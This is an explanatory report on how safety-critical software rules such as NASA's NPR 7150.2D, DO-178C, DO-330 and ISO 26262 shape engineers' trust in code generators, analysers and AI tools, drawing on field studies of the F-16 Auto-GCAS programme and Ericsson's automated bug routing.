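# How review, verification and sign-off rules shape engineers' trust in automated tools for safety-critical software

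## What are review gates and sign-off rules, and what does it mean to trust a tool?

Safety-critical software is software whose failure can kill or seriously injure people, or lose a vehicle or a mission. It runs the flight controls of airliners, the brakes of cars, hospital infusion pumps and most functions of a spacecraft. The organisations that build it rarely let one engineer alone decide that code is ready. They set review gates, scheduled points where work may not continue until a named body has examined the evidence and agreed. They also require sign-offs, recorded approvals by named people who are then accountable for the decision. Much of the evidence comes from verification, which shows that a product meets its stated requirements, and validation, which shows that it does what its users need in its real setting. A program can pass verification and still fail validation because the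 requirements themselves may be wrong.

Engineers do a large part of this work with automated tools. Code generators turn a model or specification into source code. Static analysers search code for defects without running it, simulations stand in for hardware that is expensive or already in space, and generative AI writes code and tests on request. Any of these tools can be wrong. An engineer who accepts bad output may let an error reach flight, while one who rejects a reliable tool wastes effort and may miss errors the tool would have found. Review and sign-off rules influence whether engineers rely on a tool, sometimes by design and often as a side effect.

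### One change, from requirement to flight

NASA publishes its rules in unusual detail in *NASA Software Engineering Requirements* (NASA, 2022), a directive that engineers usually cite as NPR 7150.2D. Suppose a team building an uncrewed Mars orbiter discovers that a propellant valve must close within half a second when tank pressure climbs too high, so the flight software needs a new function.

Before anyone writes code, the project manager has to record and approve the new requirement. The manager must then keep two-way links between the requirement and the hazard it controls, the design, the code and the eventual test. The project must already have named the people or groups who may authorise changes and those who may make them. Because the function controls a hazard, the project manager and the safety and mission assurance organisation decide together whether it counts as safety-critical,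 which it almost certainly does here.

The author writes the function to the project's coding standard and tests it on its own. Tools are compulsory even at this stage: NASA requires projects to run static analysis for defects, security weaknesses, test coverage and complexity. A safety-critical component may not exceed a score of 15 for cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent paths through the code, unless the project manager or a technical authority reviews the excess and waives it. (A technical authority is an official whom NASA designates to rule on exceptions.)

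Colleagues then peer review the code for defects. They must use a checklist or a formal reading technique, apply set criteria for starting and finishing, and track each action they raise until someone resolves it. The project's own plans determine which code they review.

Testing comes next. For safety-critical code, NASA asks for a demanding kind of coverage called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires testers to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Take the line "if pressure is high and the valve is open, close the valve". Two tests, one with both conditions true and one with both false, would exercise both outcomes but would not catch a programmer who mistakenly wrote "or" for "and", because the two versions behave identically in those cases. MC/DC needs three tests here: both conditions true, only the pressure condition false,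 and only the valve condition false. Either of the last two would expose the mistake. NASA recommends that someone independent of the developer design and run these tests, and a technical authority must approve any coverage below 100 percent. The team must also validate the whole software system on the real target computer or a high-fidelity simulation.

NASA's highest-ranked projects also undergo independent verification and validation (IV&V), done by people separate from the developers in management, funding and methods. According to NASA's May 2026 description of its software engineering handbook, the agency's own IV&V Facility does this work, with funding and management outside the project. The IV&V group receives the source code and development records and submits issues and risks, which the project manager must answer and track to closure. NPR 7150.2D gives the group no vote on the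 change itself. The directive is inconsistent about who may add further projects to the IV&V list. Its main text gives this authority to the head of the mission directorate, while its summary matrix and the 2026 description give it to the chief of safety and mission assurance.

Milestone reviews run from the Software Requirements Review to the Flight Readiness Review. As NASA describes them, each has entrance criteria (what the team must finish before the review), materials to examine, and exit criteria (what must happen before the review can close). Our valve function would be a small part of a large package submitted to the review board, which would include coverage data and an explanation of why the tests didn't reach any code they missed.

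Before delivery, the project manager must confirm that the software meets every requirement due in that release, or that someone has ruled on any it misses, and that the team has fixed the defects it marked for fixing. The signatures that NASA specifies in this directive are mainly for exceptions. A technical authority signs when a project wants relief from a requirement, and the responsible manager formally accepts the risk. Where human safety is at stake, the people who will bear the risk, or their official spokespersons, must also formally agree.

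### More harm, more evidence

DO-178C, a guidance document developed by the standards bodies RTCA and EUROCAE, sets out how much of this work aircraft software needs. The American aviation regulator's circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (FAA, 2017) presents DO-178C as an acceptable way to satisfy its regulations, though not the only one. A safety analysis of the system assigns each function a minimum level according to how bad its failure could be, and the developer should then meet every objective for that level. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (Umer, 2025) summarises the levels as follows.

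| Level | What a failure could do | Objectives | Coverage the tests must reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: multiple deaths, loss of the aircraft | 71 | MC/DC |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injury to a few people, possible loss of control | 69 | Every decision outcome |
| C | Major: reduced function, heavier crew workload, physical distress | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor: slight loss of capability or comfort | 26 | No structural coverage |
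| E | No effect on safety | None | None |

Levels A and B have almost the same number of objectives. They differ partly in how hard an objective is to meet. For example, the two tests that missed the "and"/"or" slip would satisfy Level B for that line but not Level A.

NASA also classifies software by letter, but its letters do not correspond to the aviation ones. Class A covers crewed spaceflight, Class B uncrewed spacecraft and large aeronautical vehicles, Class C mission support, Class D engineering design and research software, Class E the exploration of concepts, and Class F business computing. NASA assigns these classes based partly on criticality, but also on use, complexity, money invested and how far people depend on the system. Among the engineering classes, IV&V applies to A and B, while peer review and the official acceptance of development tools apply to A, B and C. The safety-critical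 label is separate from the class. A safety-critical component in Class D needs the same full MC/DC as one in Class A, whereas DO-178C requires MC/DC only for Level A.

Under NASA's software classes, a simulator that engineers use to test a crewed spacecraft during development falls into Class C, and many ground tools that support engineering design fall into Class D. The software that produces the evidence can therefore be subject to lighter rules than the software under test. NASA's separate requirement to validate and accredit tools partly closes this gap.

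Version D of the NASA directive took effect on 8 March 2022 and expires on 8 March 2027. Version E is in preparation, but NASA's handbook site still carried version D in September 2026. According to a working page from June 2026, NASA's handbook team was still building the handbook edition for version E and had yet to copy over the pages on individual requirements. In March 2026, the FAA listed its 2017 circular as active.

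It is unclear how much the extra rigour improves safety. Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, grant that aviation software has a good safety record but find that little is known about whether the standards "work", or even what working would mean. *Explicate '78*, a paper on the reasoning behind DO-178C, makes the related point that the standard does not directly explain how its objectives justify confidence in safety. So an engineer who trusts a tool because it has satisfied the rules is relying partly on an argument that the rule-writers left implicit.

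### Trust and reliance

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman defined trust in 1995 as a willingness "to be vulnerable to the actions of another party", in the expectation that the other party will do something that matters, whether or not one can monitor them. In their model, people judge the other party's ability, goodwill and integrity, and the outcome of taking a risk affects the next judgement. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025) reviews this work and later research that built on it. The idea of ability applies easily to a compiler, but the idea of goodwill does not, and philosophers still dispute whether anyone can trust a machine or only rely on it.

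Some philosophers add that people do not really trust someone they monitor. On that view, engineers who review every line from a code generator do not trust it at all. The 1995 definition is more useful here because it allows engineers to trust a tool while monitoring it. Two engineers who work under the same review rules can still differ a good deal in how willing they are to depend on the same tool.

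Trust in a tool is a person's willingness to depend on it when something is at stake and the result is uncertain. Reliance is using the tool's output, with or without checking it. *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (Aleti, Hoda and colleagues, 2026) defines trustworthiness as the properties of a system that justify relying on it, and notes that people may trust a system that lacks those properties or fail to trust one that has them. Its definition of trust covers both the disposition to rely on a system and the decision to do so. Under review rules, an engineer's willingness to rely on a tool often differs from their decision to do so, so it helps to keep the two separate.

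Calibration is the match between trust and trustworthiness. Lee and See, who adapted the 1995 model to automation in 2004, linked too much trust to misuse of a system and too little to disuse. They defined resolution as how much trust changes when a tool's capability changes, and specificity as how finely people distinguish between systems and situations when deciding what to trust. An engineer might reasonably trust a code generator for routine control logic and distrust it for timing, and a single judgment of the whole tool would not capture that difference.

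Trust can be justified, in the philosophers' sense, and still be poorly calibrated. Baltes and colleagues give the example of someone whose trust is based on performance reports that turn out to be forged. An approval record can mislead an engineer in the same way, even without forgery, if the people who approved the tool tested it on easier work than hers.

Much research on programmers does not make these distinctions. Baltes and colleagues write that studies of AI assistants often equate trust with the likelihood that a developer accepts a suggestion, and that some of these studies have co-authors whose employers have a commercial interest in adoption. They argue that this measure may not capture trust, because acceptance also depends on time pressure, the type of system, the task and the consequences of a decision. They add that one cannot tell from a high acceptance rate whether the trust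 was appropriate. They also note that many developers adopt AI assistants even though they distrust their accuracy.

The complaint is stronger where rules limit how far an engineer can act on her opinion of a tool. Suppose the author of the valve function uses a code generator that she considers unreliable on timing. She submits its output after only a light check, because NASA requires the same verification for generated code as for handwritten code, and she expects the tests on the flight computer to expose a late valve command. She also has an analyser that she trusts completely to find arithmetic overflows. Her project's plan gives no credit for its result, so a clean report would not let the team drop the manual inspection for the same fault. Running the analyser would take a day without reducing the team's other work, so she doesn't run it. A log of her behaviour would therefore show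 her relying on the generator, which she distrusts, and not on the analyser.

### How rules could act on reliance

Rules could change what an engineer does in at least five ways: through permission, evidence, cost, blame and the expectation that someone else will check. These are hypotheses, because the wording of a directive can't establish how engineers respond to it, and they may not all influence engineers in the same direction.

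Rules about permission are the bluntest kind. A NASA project must state the limits and allowable scope of auto-generated code and compare actual use with the plan. The static analysis requirement goes further by making tool use compulsory. Either kind of rule can immediately change how much engineers rely on a tool without changing how much they trust it. For example, an engineer who must run an analyser can still ignore its warnings.

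Evidence about a tool directly affects how much engineers trust it. NASA accredits a tool for a specific purpose, and aviation has a formal process, tool qualification, for showing when engineers may depend on a tool's output without fully checking it. NASA projects must also track defects in their tools and assess reported faults in reused components such as compilers and code generators. This information should help engineers calibrate their trust, which will sometimes mean trusting a tool less. It may make calibration worse if engineers remember that a tool was approved but forget what it was approved for.

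A tool saves money when a regulator or a project's plan gives it credit, meaning that its result can replace a manual activity. Without that credit, engineers must still do the work by hand, and the tool's output only supplements it. Qualifying a tool also costs money, so a team may turn down a tool it trusts because the evidence would cost more than the tool saves.

Fear of blame could make people rely on a tool less or more. A person who must sign for a result may check the tool more carefully or refuse to use it. She may also follow an approved tool against her own judgement, because that is easier to defend after a failure than overruling it.

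The engineer who wrote the valve function could submit code she doubted because she expected someone else to check it. She had to trust the later reviewers and tests, not the tool. But the peer reviewer may be counting on the test team, the test team on IV&V, and the milestone board on all of them. Her reliance is sound only if at least one of them looks closely at the timing, and she may have no way of knowing whether anyone will.

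## What did researchers find when they watched engineers work with automation?

The most direct evidence comes from a ten-week ethnography of NASA engineers who were writing control software with an autonomous tool, reported by Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2021) in *Trust in Collaborative Automation in High Stakes Software Engineering Work*. In an ethnography, researchers spend time among the people they study, watching them work and talking with them. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating and Designing for Trust in AI-powered Code Generation Tools*, describe the engineers' tool as a deterministic code generator. Such a generator always produces the same code from the same input, which a generative AI assistant may not do.

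Widder and colleagues found that four things influenced the engineers' trust: the tool's transparency, its usability, its social context and the organisation's processes. Wang and colleagues count 16 factors in the study, presumably finer divisions of these four. Studies of other workplaces show in more detail how an organisation's processes can raise or lower trust.

Widder and colleagues also concluded that engineers trust their collaboration with the tool. That differs from the 1995 definition of trust by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, in which one party depends on another. A collaboration includes the engineer's own skill at giving the tool good input and spotting bad output. The idea could be stretched to include the tests and colleagues she relies on. In that case, the engineer who wrote the valve function could trust the collaboration while distrusting the code generator.

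Adding a review to a project may raise an engineer's trust in the collaboration, but it doesn't make the generator any better. She would be wrong to carry that confidence over to a project without the review.

### A fighter jet and a bug tracker

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) takes control of an F-16 fighter just before it would hit the ground. It uses the navigation system to locate the aircraft on a stored terrain map, projects the flight path and compares it with the ground ahead. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5g and returns control to the pilot.

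In *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (2014), Niedober, Ho and colleagues surveyed 15 engineers who had worked on Auto-GCAS and interviewed 12 of them. Almost all were flight test engineers. A companion study by Koltai, Ho and colleagues, *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, covered 15 experimental test pilots who had all flown with the system. The researchers also watched test missions and went to pilots' conferences and after-work gatherings.

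These engineers were building and testing Auto-GCAS, whereas the NASA engineers were using a tool to write something else, so the comparison with code generators is an analogy. But the Auto-GCAS engineers faced a similar question about how much evidence they needed before someone's life could depend on the automation.

*Adopting Automated Bug Assignment in Practice* (Borg, Jonsson and colleagues, 2022) studied Trouble Report Routing (TRR), a machine-learning tool at the Swedish telecommunications company Ericsson that predicts which development team should deal with a bug report. Much less was at stake here, because a wrong prediction sends a bug to a team that can't fix it and has to pass it on. The researchers combined interviews with minutes of planning meetings and data from the bug tracker.

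### Interruptions and explanations

Usability determined the basic design of Auto-GCAS. Fighter pilots already had terrain warning systems, but these produced so many unnecessary warnings that pilots turned them off.

In 1997 the Auto-GCAS team ran flight tests to find out what pilots would consider a nuisance. Pilots flew towards terrain, pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort and rated their anxiety at that moment. The team found that an automatic recovery should begin no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment it could still clear the ground. Earlier research had shown that even an alert pilot needs at least 2 seconds to respond to a warning. Any warning early enough for a pilot to act on would therefore be a nuisance, so the engineers automated the recovery.

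The designers of Auto-GCAS gave first priority to doing no harm, then to staying out of the pilot's way, and only then to avoiding the ground. Interviews with pilots suggest that this ranking worked. The pilots said the system did not step in sooner than they would have acted themselves, which made them more confident that it would not disrupt a mission.

When Niedober and colleagues asked engineers to predict how much pilots would trust Auto-GCAS, one engineer gave separate answers for confidence that the system wouldn't interfere and confidence that it would save the aircraft. A software engineer could similarly trust an analyser not to flag good code but doubt that it catches every fault.

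The pilots disagreed more about transparency. As a collision approaches, two arrowheads move towards each other on the pilot's display and meet when the recovery begins. Some pilots liked the arrowheads because they showed what was about to happen and gave the pilot a chance to manoeuvre first. Others worried that pilots would use them to judge how to fly even closer to the ground. Pilots who tested the system during development generally wanted the display off by default, while those who tested it for operational use generally wanted it on.

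The tool's users at Ericsson needed both the reasons for an assignment and a running record of the tool's accuracy. The accuracy record matters more for calibrated trust because it gives people a reason to trust the tool less when its performance drops, whereas an explanation may persuade them that a wrong assignment is right.

### Whose word people took

Most of the test pilots strongly agreed that they trusted the engineers and managers behind Auto-GCAS. Some said their good opinion of these teams had led them to trust the system before they had flown it. They relied on other people's checks, much as the person who wrote the valve function relied on the test team.

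A team's competence is reasonable evidence, but it is little help in predicting the situations in which the system will fail. A pilot who has only the team's reputation to go on cannot tell those situations from the rest.

Pilots also told the researchers that they were more likely to trust a new technology if a fellow pilot presented it than if a manager or an engineer did. A peer may know more about how the system behaves in use, but this preference means that pilots could respond differently to equally good test results depending on who presents them.

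False information spread through the same community. Koltai and colleagues heard gossip that Auto-GCAS did not work, based on the crash of an aircraft that didn't have it. They also met pilots who believed they had flown with Auto-GCAS but had flown with a different system. The researchers blamed the military's heavy use of acronyms, the similar names of several systems, the long development history and possibly rumours from opponents. Engineers could misjudge a software tool in the same way if they blame it for a fault they remember from an old version or from a different product by the same supplier.

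At Ericsson, product champions (people inside the company who promoted the tool) helped TRR gain acceptance. Borg and colleagues review an older survey with similar findings, in which Premkumar and Potter questioned 90 American managers in the 1990s about the adoption of software engineering tools. The factors that mattered most were a champion, support from top management, in-house expertise, the tool's advantage over what it replaced and its cost. However, adoption doesn't establish trust, because a champion with management's backing can get a tool into daily use among people who still distrust it.

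### What the organisations' processes did

The Auto-GCAS engineers said they came to trust the system only after they had tested it thoroughly, and that their first impressions had little effect on how much they eventually trusted it. Believing that the project was important didn't make them trust it more either, though some of those most involved said it made them more careful to report their findings accurately and fairly.

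The engineers called their starting attitude "healthy skepticism", which meant withholding trust from a new system until the data supported it. They linked this attitude to the responsibility they felt to protect the test pilots, who would fly the system at its limits. Because the engineers did not fly, they tried to make up for their lack of first-hand experience by being meticulous with the data.

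This supports the idea that people check automation more carefully when they feel accountable for the result. But the accountability here was personal, because the engineers worked alongside the pilots who could die, and the two groups respected each other. Signing a form to protect people the signer will never meet might have a weaker effect. The engineers were also describing their own professional virtues, and few would tell an interviewer that they had trusted a system on first impressions.

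Niedober and colleagues tried to measure whether this trust was well calibrated. They gave the engineers a graph of trust against the system's capability, with a diagonal line showing where the two matched. Each engineer marked their position when they first heard of Auto-GCAS and their current position. On average, the second mark was closer to the line and slightly below it, indicating slightly too little trust. The 11 test pilots who completed the same exercise showed a similar pattern.

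The results are weaker evidence of well-calibrated trust than the researchers suggested, because participants judged both their own trust and the system's capability. An engineer who greatly overestimated Auto-GCAS could in good faith place herself exactly on the line where trust matches capability. The graph shows that these engineers and pilots saw themselves as cautious. Showing that they were calibrated would require comparing their expectations with the system's actual performance.

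The evidence the engineers relied on has another problem. According to Niedober and colleagues, their trust rested on tests showing that Auto-GCAS would prevent a collision in 98 percent of all cases. Koltai and colleagues describe the figure more narrowly, saying the designers intended the system to prevent up to 98 percent of historical incidents. The pilots in those incidents did not have Auto-GCAS, so it could not have changed how they flew.

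Three of the 15 test pilots said having the system would change how they flew, and one said he had flown lower more comfortably because of it. If many pilots did the same, they would get into situations that the accident records don't cover, and the 98 percent figure might no longer hold. A software team could make the same mistake if it measured a code generator on code that engineers had checked carefully, then used the good results as a reason to check less.

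The organisation also determined whether the evidence would exist. Work on Auto-GCAS began in 1984, but until 1997 the programme treated it as a support system for other flight tests rather than a main line of research. By 1996 the Air Force had no more money for it, so the team looked for foreign partners and found Sweden.

In May 2003, the US Secretary of Defense told the armed services to halve their accidents. An analysis for the Defense Department concluded that ground warnings had not reduced the rate at which pilots flew working aircraft into the ground, and that fighter aircraft could meet the target only with Auto-GCAS. The department's safety council contributed $2.5 million to start a new programme, which ran extensive tests between 2008 and 2010.

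The 2003 order gave the department a reason to pay for testing Auto-GCAS, and engineers could later cite that testing when they explained why they trusted the system. An organisation can therefore influence trust through what it funds, years before any review gate.

An organization's priorities can also lower trust. Pilots told Koltai and colleagues that combat systems often got money ahead of safety systems. Some decision-makers still believed that good pilots don't crash, an attitude summed up in the saying "CFIT weeds out the weak". CFIT, or controlled flight into terrain, is the kind of accident that Auto-GCAS prevents. The researchers argue that giving systems a low priority can make people distrust them.

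Some of the pilots held a version of the belief themselves, saying that Auto-GCAS would help their colleagues but that they didn't need it. To win support, its backers presented Auto-GCAS as an improvement in combat as well as safety. That may have helped with funding, but the researchers themselves warned that overconfident pilots could misuse the system as a combat tool.

### When mistakes are cheap

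Ericsson could build trust in TRR by letting it make real mistakes, which a spacecraft team can rarely do. TRR gives each prediction a confidence score. If the score is above a set threshold, the report goes straight to the predicted team. Otherwise a human coordinator assigns it, sometimes with TRR's prediction as a suggestion. The threshold is a permission rule that fixes in advance when the company will act on TRR's output without a human check, so no individual coordinator has to decide how far to trust the tool.

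TRR made its first fully automatic assignment on 10 April 2019. Since then it has automatically routed about 30 percent of incoming reports with 75 percent accuracy, which means it sends seven or eight of every 100 incoming reports to the wrong team. Ericsson still resolves the automatically routed reports around 21 percent faster, and the tool has saved very experienced engineers many hours of work.

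Although Borg and colleagues used a causal analysis as well as simple averages, TRR may not account for all of the speed gain. It handles only the reports for which its predictions have high confidence, and these may be easier to fix.

An error rate of one in four would be absurd for the valve function but can be acceptable for routing bugs, because a wrong assignment wastes time and is usually noticed when the receiving team passes the report on. This feedback is imperfect, since a complex bug may move between teams simply because several need to work on it. It is still far better than the feedback a flight software team gets, because a valve command that arrives slightly late may cause no trouble for years before it causes a problem.

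Ericsson's engineers were concerned about TRR's mistakes even though the stakes were low. Borg and colleagues compare TRR with a similar tool at the Turkish bank IsBank, which assigns every incoming issue, about 380 a day. The researchers there reported no objections to the tool, and the bank considered it an improvement even though it was slightly less accurate than people. Ericsson had sceptics, and they saw wrong assignments as a bigger problem. Borg and colleagues think adoption was harder at Ericsson mainly because of the company's size and the complexity of its products.

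The benefits also varied within the company: teams working on high-level modules were more positive about TRR, while those on low-level modules experienced some drawbacks. Such differences may not show up in an average accuracy of 75 percent. A team that often receives other teams' bugs has good reason to trust the tool less than the company as a whole does.

Introducing TRR gradually gave Ericsson time to deal with such problems, and its processes changed along with the tool. Borg and colleagues report that adopting TRR led to process improvements, greater awareness of the process and more communication. Experience with a tool can therefore change an organisation's rules, even as those rules shape engineers' trust in it.

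### What one workplace can and cannot show

Fieldwork is good for finding mechanisms that nobody thought to test. One pilot who flies lower because he feels protected is enough to show that a safety system can encourage risk. But one case doesn't show how common the effect is, and a sample of 15 test pilots can't give a useful estimate of its frequency among the thousands who fly in ordinary squadrons.

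Koltai and colleagues suggest three possible reasons why the pilots trusted Auto-GCAS slightly too little. The pilots may have feared the consequences of trusting it too much, had too little experience with it or learned the habit at test pilot school. All three could apply to the same person, and the researchers say they cannot separate cause from coincidence based on their interviews.

If every engineer in an organisation works under the same gates and sign-offs, researchers who study only that organisation have no comparison group to show how engineers would treat a tool without those rules. An engineer may say that a review made her trust a code generator more, and she may be right, but her trust may also have grown because she had used the generator for longer by then.

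Some participants and researchers in these studies also had ties to the tools being studied. Koltai and colleagues warn that their participants had helped to develop and test Auto-GCAS, which may have made them too positive. Mark Skoog of NASA, a co-author of both Auto-GCAS papers, had worked on the system's terrain maps. At Ericsson, three of the five authors were employees, and TRR grew out of the research team's own prototype. These ties gave the researchers access that outsiders would have struggled to get, but they are also a reason to give more weight to the problems the studies report, such as the rumours, the risk of misuse and the unhappy low-level teams, than to their praise.

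The results are also hard to combine. The Auto-GCAS researchers asked people how much they trusted a system, while much of the Ericsson data concerns what the tool did and how quickly engineers fixed the bugs. Baltes and colleagues note that software engineering papers rarely define trust explicitly or connect their results to an established model of trust. Even one person's trust in one tool can vary. The 17 developers Wang and colleagues interviewed about AI code generators said their trust depended on the stakes and complexity of the task.

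Ericsson and IsBank introduced the same kind of tool for the same job, but only one met resistance, so a result from one organisation may not apply to another. The gap between the people studied and the eventual users is even wider for Auto-GCAS. Both papers predate its planned entry into service in summer 2014, when ordinary F-16 pilots, who had neither helped test the system nor met its engineers, would start flying with it.

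## When do the standards let engineers use a tool's output without rechecking it?

Aviation engineers may use a tool's output without rechecking it once they have qualified the tool for that use. According to AFuzion's *DO-330 Introduction*, a consultancy's guide to the rules, a tool needs no qualification if someone verifies its output, however unreliable the tool is. If nobody does, and the tool removes, shortens or automates work that the standard requires, the team almost always has to qualify it.

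In return, the regulator gives the team certification credit for the tool's result, and the team can stop doing that work by hand. Pothon (2013) explains in *DO-330/ED-215* that the committee behind the rules wanted to encourage tool use because tools can be more reliable than people at some kinds of analysis. It required a tool to be at least as dependable as the manual process it replaces, but not perfect, since people also miss things.

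### How aviation sets the level

DO-178C sorts tools by the harm that an error in them could do. DO-330, a companion document from December 2011, lists what a team must then do to qualify them. The FAA accepts this method, and European guidance closely follows the American circular. DO-178C has three criteria:

- **Criterion 1** covers a tool whose output becomes part of the airborne software and which could insert an error. Code generators are the main example.
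- **Criterion 2** covers a tool that automates verification and could miss an error, if the team also uses its result to justify dropping or reducing other work. That work may be another verification activity or a development activity that affects the software.
- **Criterion 3** covers a tool that could miss an error, if the team claims credit only for the task the tool performs. A program that checks code against a coding standard, for example, earns credit for that objective alone.

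The same tool can meet criterion 2 or criterion 3, depending on what the team claims its output justifies. Suppose an aircraft project used the overflow analyser that the valve function's author trusts. If a clean report replaced only the manual inspection for overflows, the analyser would meet criterion 3. If the team also dropped the tests designed to provoke overflows, or left out code that guards against them, it would meet criterion 2.

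Pothon explains that the larger claim, under criterion 2, needs more evidence because it removes a layer of verification. DO-178C relies on several layers so that one can catch what another misses. The team therefore has to show that the tool is thorough enough to make the removed layer unnecessary.

The criterion and the software level together determine the tool qualification level (TQL), which ranges from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. The test-tool company LDRA lists the combinations as follows.

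| What the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert an error (criterion 1) | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, while the team drops other work because of its result (criterion 2) | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss an error, with credit only for its own task (criterion 3) | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A team can reach TQL-5 without help from the tool's supplier. The team writes down what the project needs from the tool, installs the tool where engineers will use it and tests it there against those needs. It must also check that the written needs match the credit it is claiming, and consider whether any known faults in the tool matter.

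To qualify a tool at TQL-4, someone must describe all its functions, including those the project doesn't use, give some detail of its architecture, and verify that it behaves as described. Usually only the supplier has this information. Pothon notes that a team that cannot get it may still qualify the tool at TQL-5 and accept less credit. Qualifying a tool at TQL-1 takes work comparable to developing the flight software itself.

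DO-330 also allows a team to increase its reliance on a tool gradually. The team first qualifies a verification tool at TQL-5, continues its other checks and records what they find. If some of those checks never find an error, the team can use the record to support a TQL-4 qualification and drop those checks. Calibrated trust ought to develop in close to this way, though a check that found nothing is weak evidence if there were few errors to find.

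Engineers still have some checks to do even when a code generator is qualified at TQL-1. According to Pothon, the qualification gives confidence that the generator has translated the model into source code completely and correctly. Engineers can therefore claim credit for objectives they would otherwise meet by reviewing the code, but the qualification cannot show that the model was right. The team must also confirm that the generator processed every input file, and it can analyse the worst-case running time only after the code exists. Under these rules, the author of the valve function would still have to check the timing she doubts.

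Qualifying a generator can also reduce testing. Under the most permissive arrangement DO-330 describes, the team tests the generator once, during qualification, on a representative set of input files, and doesn't repeat the equivalent low-level tests for each new version of the flight software. The team has to show that the set represents the files it will use later.

### Cars, factories and spacecraft

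The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, has a similar scheme in part 8, but it requires engineers to estimate how likely they are to notice a tool's mistakes. They rate tool impact as TI1 if a malfunction could neither introduce an error into the product nor cause one to go undetected, and TI2 otherwise. They rate tool error detection as TD1 if they have high confidence that their process would prevent or catch the malfunction, TD2 if they have medium confidence and TD3 if less.

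These judgements give a tool confidence level (TCL). Any TI1 tool is TCL1 and needs no qualification. A TI2 tool is TCL1, TCL2 or TCL3 according to whether its error detection is TD1, TD2 or TD3. Unlike in aviation, the highest number, TCL3, is the most demanding level.

The automotive scheme allows for a check that catches some mistakes but not others, which suits real projects. It also gives a team a reason to exaggerate how well its later checks catch mistakes, because a claim of high confidence can remove the need to qualify the tool. DO-330 applies the same idea more cautiously. A team may propose a lower TQL because other activities would probably catch the same errors, but it should coordinate closely with the certification authority.

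LDRA's *Clarifying and fulfilling test tool qualification requirements* describes four ways to build confidence in a tool: testing it with a validation suite, evaluating how its supplier developed it, citing its successful use on comparable work, and developing it to a safety standard. The supplier's development process and the tool's past use are generally not enough for the most critical applications. The German inspection bodies known as TÜV certify tools for general use, and automotive teams can often cite such a certificate. The certificate does not count under DO-330, which requires tools to be qualified for every project.

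ISO 26262 grew out of IEC 61508, a general standard for industrial safety systems. IEC 61508 divides tools into three classes. T1 tools, such as text editors, have no effect on the executable code. T2 tools help to verify the code and could miss an error, while T3 tools contribute to the code and could introduce one. For T2 and T3 tools, the team must assess "the level of reliance placed on the tools" and how they might fail, and then take appropriate measures. LDRA points out that the standard doesn't explain what those measures are, and that the railway and medical device standards are similarly vague.

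NASA's *SWE-136*, the agency's handbook page on tool accreditation, says the project manager must "validate and accredit" the tools required to develop or maintain software. This requirement has barely changed over four versions of the software directive. The organisation best placed to judge a tool accredits it, and in practice the software technical authority usually makes the decision. The requirement covers compilers, code generators and coverage tools, but not indirect tools such as defect databases.

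NASA has no equivalent of the TQL table and leaves the steps of accreditation to each project. It suggests questions about a tool's status, including whether its accreditation is current, applies to the task and will last for the whole development. NASA also warns that tools with separate accreditations may never have worked together, in which case the combination needs its own accreditation.

The larger difference is that qualifying a code generator lets an aviation team drop some checks, while accrediting one doesn't by itself let a NASA team do so. An aviation team can also avoid qualifying the generator by checking all its output. A NASA team has to accredit the generator even if it checks all the output, and the directive requires the same verification for generated code as for handwritten code. Accreditation may still give engineers a good reason to trust the tool.

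### One AI system, three uses

Suppose a team working on Level A flight control software has an AI system that can write code and read test logs.

In the simplest case, the AI drafts a function, and engineers review and test it as fully as if a colleague had written it. The AI could insert an error, which would make it a criterion 1 tool, but it needs no qualification because people verify everything it produces and the team claims no credit for using it. A car company would also find that the tool needs no qualification. The tool's impact is TI2, but if the company can defend high confidence in its reviews and tests, error detection is TD1 and the tool is TCL1.

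Suppose the system reads the test logs and decides which tests passed, and nobody checks its decisions. It can't put a fault into the software, but it could miss one. If the team claims credit only for examining the test results, the system falls under criterion 3 and needs TQL-5. If the team also uses a series of passes to justify skipping a separate analysis, the system falls under criterion 2 and needs TQL-4. At a car company, the system would be a TCL3 tool if no later check would expose a false pass.

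A tool that decides whether Level A tests pass can qualify at the lowest level even if no one rechecks its results. The reasoning is that a false pass does harm only if the software already contains a fault and the other layers of verification also miss it.

To qualify the AI at TQL-5, the team would have to state what it must detect, such as every run in which a control surface moves too late, and test it on logs that contain known failures. But a short conventional script could compare response times with a limit and would be much easier to qualify. The AI is most useful when engineers can't reduce a good result to a rule, which is also when the team will find it hardest to specify what the AI should do.

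Finally, the team might put the AI's code into the aircraft without checking it. On Level A software, this use falls under criterion 1, so the tool needs TQL-1. For a code generator, that means writing down every rule the tool uses to turn its input into code, verifying those rules and testing that the tool follows them. Nobody can write such a list for a large language model. Even if someone could, the team would still have to do the work that no generator's qualification covers, such as timing analysis.

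### A narrow approval

A qualification applies to a tool as one project uses it. *A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework Deployable in Systems and Tools* (2021) notes that the user is fully responsible for the qualification, although suppliers can help by selling kits of documents and tests. LDRA sells such kits for its own tools but leaves the user to ensure that the tests cover every kind of code construct in the project. If programmers start using a language feature that the tests never exercised, the evidence no longer fully covers their use of the tool, even though the tool hasn't changed.

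*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) lists what must stay the same before a team can reuse a qualified tool with no new work: the qualification level, the supporting records, the operating environment, the operational requirements and the tool's version. The applicant has to prove that they match. (Pothon adds that a project needing a lower level can also reuse the tool.)

A change doesn't automatically cancel a tool's qualification. If only the environment changes, such as when the team buys new workstations, the users can assess the effect themselves and may not need the supplier's help. If the tool itself changes, someone has to work out which parts of the verification to repeat.

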